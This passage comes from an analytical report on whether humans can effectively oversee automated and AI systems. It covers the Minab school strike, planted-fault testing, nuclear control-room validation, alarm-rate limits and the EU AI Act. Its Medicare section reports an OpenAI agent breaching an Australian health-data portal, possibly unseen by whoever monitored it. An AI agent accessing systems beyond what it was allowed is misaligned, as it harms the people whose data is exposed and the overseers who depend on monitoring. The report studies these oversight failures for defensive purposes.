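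The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the shootings, doubted that this would be enough without much better training. He argued that a crew trained mainly through routine drills would not know when to overrule the software, so the system would in practice be fully automatic. The board's remedy would make oversight more feasible for crews with the expertise to use the added control, but Hawley thought that many crews lacked it.

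### Minab: press reports without an official account

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. In a July letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), lawmakers cited reports that the strike had killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. A UN mission put the total at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

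US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and how.

Press reports suggest that the people who reviewed the target in the Iran school strike may have had the wrong information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information identified a school there. But reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new images with old ones. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that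 the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

If these reports are accurate, the case resembles the earlier database example, because a more careful reviewer with the same information would have done no better. The job would then have been infeasible if reviewers could not have found the newer information in the time they had.

Nobody has publicly established how long reviewers spent on each target. *Newsweek* reported in November that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single reviewer would have had less than a minute and a half per target, while 100 people working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each. Analysts may also have reviewed some targets before the war began. The number of strikes is therefore a reason to suspect that reviewers were rushed, but it doesn't prove that they were.

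Bloomberg reported in September that the US military had relied too much on AI in its strike on an Iranian school, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the claim but also lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as causes, so its headline goes further than the reporting. Semafor's sources blamed people instead of AI. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

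The official account is much less detailed. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a preliminary assessment pointed to a US missile and that the military opened a formal investigation in March. The lawmakers' letter cites reports that investigators submitted their findings in April and that senior officials were still reviewing them in July. KEYT reported that the military had not ordered a further review of the intelligence, although it almost always does so immediately after such a strike. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would stay unpublished until after the elections on 3 November. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *Newsweek*.

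The competing explanations could be true together. Maven may have worked as Palantir intended but used old data, and people may have trusted the result too readily. David Petraeus, a retired US general, told a conference in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if so, human approval provides little protection when the person cannot discover that the target is a school.

### The Medicare breach: an unknown overseer

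Even less is on record about an OpenAI agent that breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in *Information Age*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

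These dates do not show who noticed the breach or when, or whether anyone was watching the agent. If OpenAI knew in June, someone may have been monitoring properly, and the failure was in not telling Australia. If nobody knew until September, the monitoring failed. Someone may also have been watching during the breach but seen only actions that looked normal, in which case oversight may have been infeasible with the information on the screen. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

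### What recurs, and what is missing

In the three cases with the fullest records, people had time to act once they knew what to do. A pilot can flip two switches in seconds, Knight had 45 minutes to disconnect a router, and the San Antonio driver needed less than half of the visible distance to stop. An analyst who had timed only the intervention would have judged all three jobs feasible. The overseers had trouble earlier, in noticing the problem or working out which of several possible problems it was. The Patriot crews and, if the press reports are right, the people who reviewed the Minab target had a different difficulty, because they had little independent evidence to check the machine against.

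Companies also weakened or left out automatic safeguards because they expected a person to step in. Boeing's hazard rating depended on a quick response from pilots, Ford's cruise control ignored stationary cars at high speed, and Knight's monitoring screen could not stop a trade. These choices may have been reasonable, since automatic safeguards can cause harm too, but each company needed better evidence that the person would respond.

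Such cases cannot show how often human oversight works, because investigators usually open a case only after someone has died or lost money. Suppose they find ten disasters in which an overseer missed a dangerous fault. Those ten investigations would look the same whether overseers had faced 20 such faults in total and caught half of them, or had faced 10,000 and caught 99.9%.

Studying only failures can also make an ordinary working condition look like a cause. If confusing alarms were present in 80% of accidents and 80% of the emergencies that people handled well, they would not explain why some emergencies ended in accidents. An investigator has to study both groups to compare these rates.

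Successful interventions mostly leave no report. The Lion Air crew who recovered are well known only because their aircraft crashed on its next flight, and the NTSB interviewed the woman who avoided the Honda only because another car then hit it. Failures can go uncounted too. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that the federal database of crashes involving such systems is probably incomplete. Missed faults that do no harm are even less likely to be recorded. Because both successes and failures are missing, the record can make oversight look either worse or better than it is.

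A single well-documented case can still disprove a claim that overseers will always succeed or always fail. The two 737 MAX crashes disproved Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, while another crew's recovery showed that pilots could regain control. To estimate how often overseers succeed, an organisation has to record the harm they prevent as carefully as the harm they miss.

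## Checking a claimed limit of oversight

A workload study, a set of interviews or an accident report may suggest that nobody could do a particular oversight job. Before an organisation responds by hiring more people, slowing its AI system down or no longer using it, it needs to know whether the limit is real and applies to its own overseers. Validation means checking whether a claimed limit predicts what happens with other people, cases and settings.

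### Stating a claim that could turn out to be wrong

The claim "People cannot keep up with AI agents" is too vague to test, because its supporters could explain away any team that did keep up. A testable claim specifies the overseers, the task, the conditions, the standard of performance and the point at which people fall short of it. The table lists these details for the company in the workload example, whose reviewers stopped 93% of faulty actions at 20 requests an hour and 84% at 25.

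| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Overseers | Reviewers who have finished the company's training and done the job for three months |
| Task | Approve or reject one AI agent's database commands on the current approval screen |
| Conditions | Working alone in four-hour shifts, with about one faulty request in 100 |
| Standard | Stop at least 90% of commands that would destroy customer data, and refuse no more than 5% of sound ones |
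| Point of failure | 25 requests an hour |

The claim would be false if another trained team stopped 95% of the destructive commands at that rate and refused few sound ones.

A company that wants to show that oversight is infeasible should test well-trained, motivated reviewers and give them every advantage the real job allows. If it wants to show that oversight works, it should instead test ordinary reviewers, including some near the end of a shift.

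### Four checks

A second analyst should reach the same result from the same evidence. The company can give that person the recordings and the definition of a faulty command but withhold the first analyst's conclusion. The two analysts may still disagree about whether a reviewer who asked the agent a question and then approved the command had "stopped" it. If one counts 84% of faulty commands as stopped and the other counts 91%, the company doesn't know whether the team met the 90% standard. Analysts of the Tempe crash disagreed far more widely about its causes.

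The limit should also predict misses in new cases. Analysts must set it before they see the new results, because a limit adjusted to one set of results will fit that set well. The neural networks that Schvaneveldt and colleagues trained to predict overload did much worse on new data for this reason.

Hagl, Hunger and colleagues (2026) tested a predicted limit in this way in *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident*. Air traffic controllers in upper airspace normally work only in sectors for which they hold an endorsement. The German Aerospace Center built a tool that compares a controller's past experience with the expected demands of a sector, then labels the controller "able" or "not able" to work there. Seventeen controllers from the Maastricht control centre each completed five simulator runs of about 40 minutes, two in their own sectors and three in unfamiliar ones. The runs included emergencies,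 bad weather and military activity.

If the tool had found a real limit, controllers should have coped worse in the sectors marked "not able" than in those marked "able". They reported more difficulty in unfamiliar sectors than in their own, but none of their ratings differed significantly between the two labels. Hagl and colleagues report that average ratings stayed within the limits they had set in advance, even in the "not able" sectors. However, controllers in those sectors averaged 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 6 when asked whether they had to engage their mental resources strongly. That average is on the unfavourable side of the midpoint, which seems to contradict the report.

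The tool may have been too cautious, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. No controller caused a safety event in any run, but the "not able" label could still be right. Even if the 51 runs in unfamiliar sectors were independent, the absence of events would rule out only an event rate above about 6% per run, and air traffic control has to be far safer than that.

A limit found in a laboratory also has to hold for real overseers at work. Airport security has a method for testing this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes Threat Image Projection, software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and tells screeners whether they caught them. A company could likewise put fake requests into its reviewers' normal queue and make sure that none is carried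 out if a reviewer approves it.

However, reviewers who expect planted requests and get feedback on each one will probably stay more alert, which is partly why the EDPS recommends the method. If the company plants requests for a month, gets a good result and then stops, it can't assume that the reviewers will keep performing as well.

Finally, the company has to test the limit again when the AI or the job changes. A new model may make different mistakes, and a new approval screen may hide a detail that reviewers relied on. Even an improvement in the AI can make oversight harder. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day and an update cuts faults from one in 50 to one in 1,000. The reviewer used to see two faults a day and now sees one every ten working days, so they get much less practice at catching faults and have much less reason to expect them.

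### How many planted faults are enough

Reviewers who stop every fault in a short test may be good or just lucky. If their true hit rate is p and the faults are independent, the chance that they stop all n faults is pⁿ. A team with a hit rate of 80% would stop all 14 faults in a test only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so stopping all 14 supports a hit rate above 80% with 95% confidence. To support a hit rate above 95% with the same confidence, reviewers would have to stop 59 out of 59 faults, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

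A team can miss a fault and still pass if the test includes more faults. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence.

| Faults missed | Hit rate above 80% | Hit rate above 90% | Hit rate above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

The company has to choose a row before the test begins. If it plans 14 faults, sees one miss and adds faults until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

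A company that can't prove its oversight works hasn't necessarily proved that it doesn't. With 14 faults and a standard of 80%, a team has to miss at least six before the company can conclude with the same confidence that the team's hit rate is below 80%. If the team misses between one and five, the company can't conclude either way. Short tests are often inconclusive even for good teams, since a team with a true hit rate of 90% would stop all 14 faults only 23% of the time.

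These figures assume that each fault is a separate piece of evidence. Fifty-nine faults given to one reviewer support a claim about that reviewer, but say little about colleagues who may be less careful. If several reviewers each receive several faults, the number of independent faults is roughly

effective number = total faults / [1 + (faults per reviewer − 1) × r]

where r measures how alike one reviewer's results are. It is 0 if knowing that a reviewer caught one fault does not help predict whether they will catch the next, and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. Suppose six reviewers stop all of ten faults each. With r at 0.2, the 60 faults are worth about 21, which supports a hit rate above 87%, not 95%. With r at 1, they are worth only six, and the supported rate falls to 61%.

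A test in which nobody missed anything gives no information about r, so the company has to estimate r from earlier results or make a pessimistic guess. The company can avoid the problem by giving each reviewer a single fault, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, but that takes many people. The faults also need to differ, because if 59 reviewers all stop the same obviously dangerous command, the company learns only that they can recognise that command.

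### How nuclear regulators test a control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a much more developed procedure for checking that people can do a supervisory job. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012) set it out in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, the guide to reviewing plant licences mentioned earlier, better known as NUREG-0711. The procedure's main test is integrated system validation, in which crews work through difficult events in a simulator to show that the equipment, software, procedures and staff can together run the plant safely.

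*Integrated System Validation*, a 1997 background report by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, argues that reliable components are not enough to validate a complex system, because performance depends on how the parts work together. Engineers had previously considered evidence of component reliability sufficient. An approval screen, an alert and a trained reviewer may each pass their own tests, yet the reviewer may miss the alert because it appears while the screen is showing something else.

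An applicant seeking to build or modify a plant first chooses the events to simulate. These events must include heavy workloads, sudden bursts of activity after a quiet period, failed instruments, and situations designed to provoke mistakes. The NRC warns against favouring events that are familiar, easy to set up or likely to end well. One of its examples is a burst tube in a steam generator while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it are broken. Operators see only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The equivalent for an AI agent is a fault that triggers no alarm and leaves only weak clues.

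The people who run the test must never have worked on the design. Participants should be licensed operators who represent the range of people who will do the job, which rules out designers, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for performing well. They train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test events. The test must also cover the smallest crew the plant would allow on shift.

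Before the test, the applicant decides what to measure and which results are acceptable. Some measures determine whether the design passes, while others only help to explain the result. For example, the applicant might require a crew to restore cooling within a certain time and use workload ratings to find out why a crew took too long. Someone other than the original analyst then checks the analysis. The applicant must leave a margin for error because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test. The applicant must also fix any failure on a pass-or-fail measure before the NRC accepts the design.

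The procedure also requires a new validation for any later modification that may change what operators do or make their work more complex or demanding. A minor change may not need one if it is unlikely to affect workload or errors.

Even a careful simulator test leaves out some of the pressures of real work. Participants may try harder because they know someone is watching, and they don't have to choose between safety and production. The NRC therefore wants applicants to document such limitations. These limitations would matter just as much in a test of people who oversee AI, because in real work their managers may complain when approvals cause delays.

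Few companies could run a full validation every time an AI agent changes. They could still do the easier parts, such as setting the pass mark in advance and having someone outside the design team choose the faults. They could run a short test with planted faults after each update, and a longer one when results get worse or the job changes substantially.

### Milford Haven and the limit on alarms

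Alarm limits show how a workload limit can spread through an industry before anyone has tested it properly. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a control valve that was shut although the control system indicated it was open. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. There were also too many alarms for operators to respond effectively. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds on average.

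The HSE later published a study of alarm systems in industry. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, used much of it in its guide EEMUA 191. The fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* lists the figures from the first edition.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | The guide's judgement |
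|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 | The goal |
| Normal operation | 2 | Manageable |
| Normal operation | 5 | Probably too demanding |
| First ten minutes after an upset | Fewer than 10 | Manageable |
| First ten minutes after an upset | More than 20 | Hard to cope with |

The International Society for Automation adopted similar figures. IChemE calls it an "alarm flood" when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times the ten-alarm threshold.

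Many plants miss these targets. A survey of 37 operators' consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, more than twice the goal. At an Esso plant, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

Plants generally accepted the figures, but a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University to check them. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) describes the first experiment, in which 39 student volunteers operated a simulated pipeline at five alarm rates. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but their performance dropped severely at 20. The published version of the thesis recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute, which matches the guide's figure for the period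 after an upset.

The researchers then tested professional pipeline operators in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011). Each operator completed six one-hour scenarios at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports that the operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms in ten minutes leave only 20 seconds for each, so alarms began to queue. The operators dealt with important alarms about as quickly as before by spending less time on minor ones.

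The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. At ten alarms per ten minutes, the two groups performed about the same, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A limit based on the students would therefore have been too low for experienced operators, so a limit has to be checked with the people who do the job. The article concludes that the guide's figures are conservative, though one of its authors is heavily involved in the consortium.

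That conclusion holds only for operators who have nothing else to do, because participants in the experiments had no other work. The paper states this limit and adds that an alarm rate means little unless it comes with a description of the operator's other work. The goal of one alarm per ten minutes is best understood as leaving time for the rest of the job, since even students handled ten times as many without slowing down.

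The results reported for the professionals were also about speed. Someone can respond to an alarm quickly without understanding its cause, and the operators at Milford Haven needed to work out that a valve was shut when their screens showed it as open. A company also cannot simply apply the alarm figures to an AI agent's approval requests. If a proper review takes two minutes, five requests fill a ten-minute period.

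Reducing the number of alarms doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed published attempts to do so in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* and found that they had worked less well than engineers expected, apparently because removing alarms also deprived operators of information. In their own experiment, people looked for target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total. The speed at which alarms appeared affected how well people detected the targets, but the share of targets did not. The slowest speed was one alarm every eight seconds, or 75 in ten minutes, so the experiment could not test the guide's much lower limits.

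EEMUA 191 also contains a questionnaire that operators use to rate how useful each alarm is, from one that requires action to one that is a nuisance. A formula turns the answers into a score, and the guide recommends a score below 2.0. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) tested whether operators agreed with one another. In one simulated exercise, 13 qualified operators rated the same 28 alarms, and in another, six operators rated 23.

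Atkinson measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, and got 0.175 and 0.196. Krippendorff suggests at least 0.80 when mistakes would have serious consequences and at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Part of the disagreement may come from the categories, since a single alarm can prompt both a check and an action. But a plant that used the questionnaire could get a different score just by asking different operators.

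The original HSE study warned that the weights in the formula were "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA 191 left out this warning, though it said that the target came from industrial experience, not theory. By the third edition, that caveat was gone too. Atkinson also points out that safety studies often assume, with little justification, that operators will respond properly to nine out of ten alarms. To support a rate above 90%, a plant would need operators to respond properly to 29 independent test alarms in a row.

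### When methods disagree

Two methods can produce different results for the same job because they measure different things. The NRC expects measures of the same thing to agree. For example, a crew's answers about their situation awareness should agree with an observer's rating of it. If they don't, the NRC wants applicants to find out why. The table lists some likely disagreements in the oversight of AI.

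| What the methods report | Possible explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Workload ratings are low, but reviewers miss planted faults | The screen lacks the evidence, or reviewers are barely checking | Add the evidence for some reviewers and warn others to expect faults |
| Reviewers describe careful review, but logs show approval within two seconds | They approve by habit, or they checked the work somewhere else first | Look for records of earlier checks, then plant faults |
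| The time margin is ample, but reviewers act too late in an exercise | They notice the problem late | Start timing when the fault begins, not when the reviewer responds |
| Workload ratings are high, but reviewers stop nearly every fault | They are making an effort they may not be able to sustain | Repeat the test at the end of a shift and over several weeks |
| Reviewers stop planted faults, but an audit finds real ones they missed | The planted faults were too easy or of the wrong kind | Base new test faults on the ones they missed |

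If reviewers rate their workload as low but miss faults, the job still fails its standard, because the standard is about stopping faults. The low ratings make overload a less likely cause, so hiring more reviewers or slowing the agent down might achieve nothing. The online shop's approval screen could easily have produced this combination of low ratings and missed faults.

When reviewers say in interviews that they check carefully but the logs record instant approval, the logs are better evidence of how long the request was open. They do not prove that nobody reviewed the work, because a developer may have read the agent's changes in another program before the approval prompt appeared. If records from that program show no activity either, the reviewers were probably describing what they believe they ought to do. Planting a fault in the work can settle whether the quick approvals are dangerous,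 provided that the fault would be visible wherever the reviewers say they check.

Bodily signals can disagree with ratings too. The air traffic controllers in the Maastricht study reported lower situation awareness in unfamiliar sectors, but their heart rate variability did not change significantly. They may have found the work harder without becoming stressed, or the heart measure may not have been sensitive enough to detect stress. Averaging the two measures would give a moderate result that matches neither.

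If a company chooses the deciding measure in advance, it can avoid arguing over which result to believe. If the results still conflict, it should treat the limit as unsettled. Meanwhile, the company would be prudent to assume that the reviewers will miss faults that could cause serious harm.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people generally have to confirm it separately.

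The article does not set a minimum hit rate or require an experiment with overseers. Providers must assess their oversight measures in the system's technical documentation, but they might do this by describing a stop button and a training course. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test is more demanding because a well-designed button may still go unused.

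When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set Article 14 to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone who has to comply can find the date for their type of system in the current version of the Act.

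The EDPS guide, published in September 2025, goes much further into how organisations can find out whether oversight works, though it offers no legal interpretation and so doesn't settle what Article 14 demands. It lists assumptions that often turn out to be false, such as that overseers know what to do, have the authority to do it, and can make up for a defective system. The EDPS calls for regular external audits that examine the people as well as the technology, including how often overseers simply accept the system's output. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like Claude Code's approval rate, that figure doesn't by itself show whether people caught the system's mistakes.

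An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the Act, argues that providers should have to run randomised controlled trials before their high-risk systems go on the market. Its author objects that the Act assumes designers have made effective oversight possible. The article also proposes that nobody use a system in its current form if overseers cannot prevent its biases. In the author's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

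Research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS cites, supports the concern about bias. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, the researchers found that people were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. A written description of those overseers' powers would not have revealed this.

The main arguments against compulsory trials are practical. Detecting a fall in missed faults from 20% to 10% takes about 200 independent faults in each group, and more if each reviewer handles several. A hospital or small company might struggle to find enough qualified reviewers, and the AI may change before the trial ends. Providers could train reviewers on the kinds of faults they expected in the test, and customers might remove other safeguards after a pass. Deliberately giving reviewers bad advice about real patients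 or job applicants would be unethical, so many trials would have to use simulated cases, and reviewers may behave differently at work.

These are better arguments against requiring a large trial for every system than against requiring any test. A planted-fault test with 29 independent faults is much cheaper and could still expose a reviewer who approves everything. Where a provider relies on human oversight to prevent serious harm, the law could require such a test and have someone independent choose the faults. The EDPS presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux under which institutions would publish the results of tests of human oversight. To be useful, the results would need to include the number of faults and reviewers, the kinds of faults, and how many sound decisions the reviewers wrongly rejected. If reviewers failed, the provider could no longer count their approval as protection,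 but it could redesign the job or add automatic safeguards.
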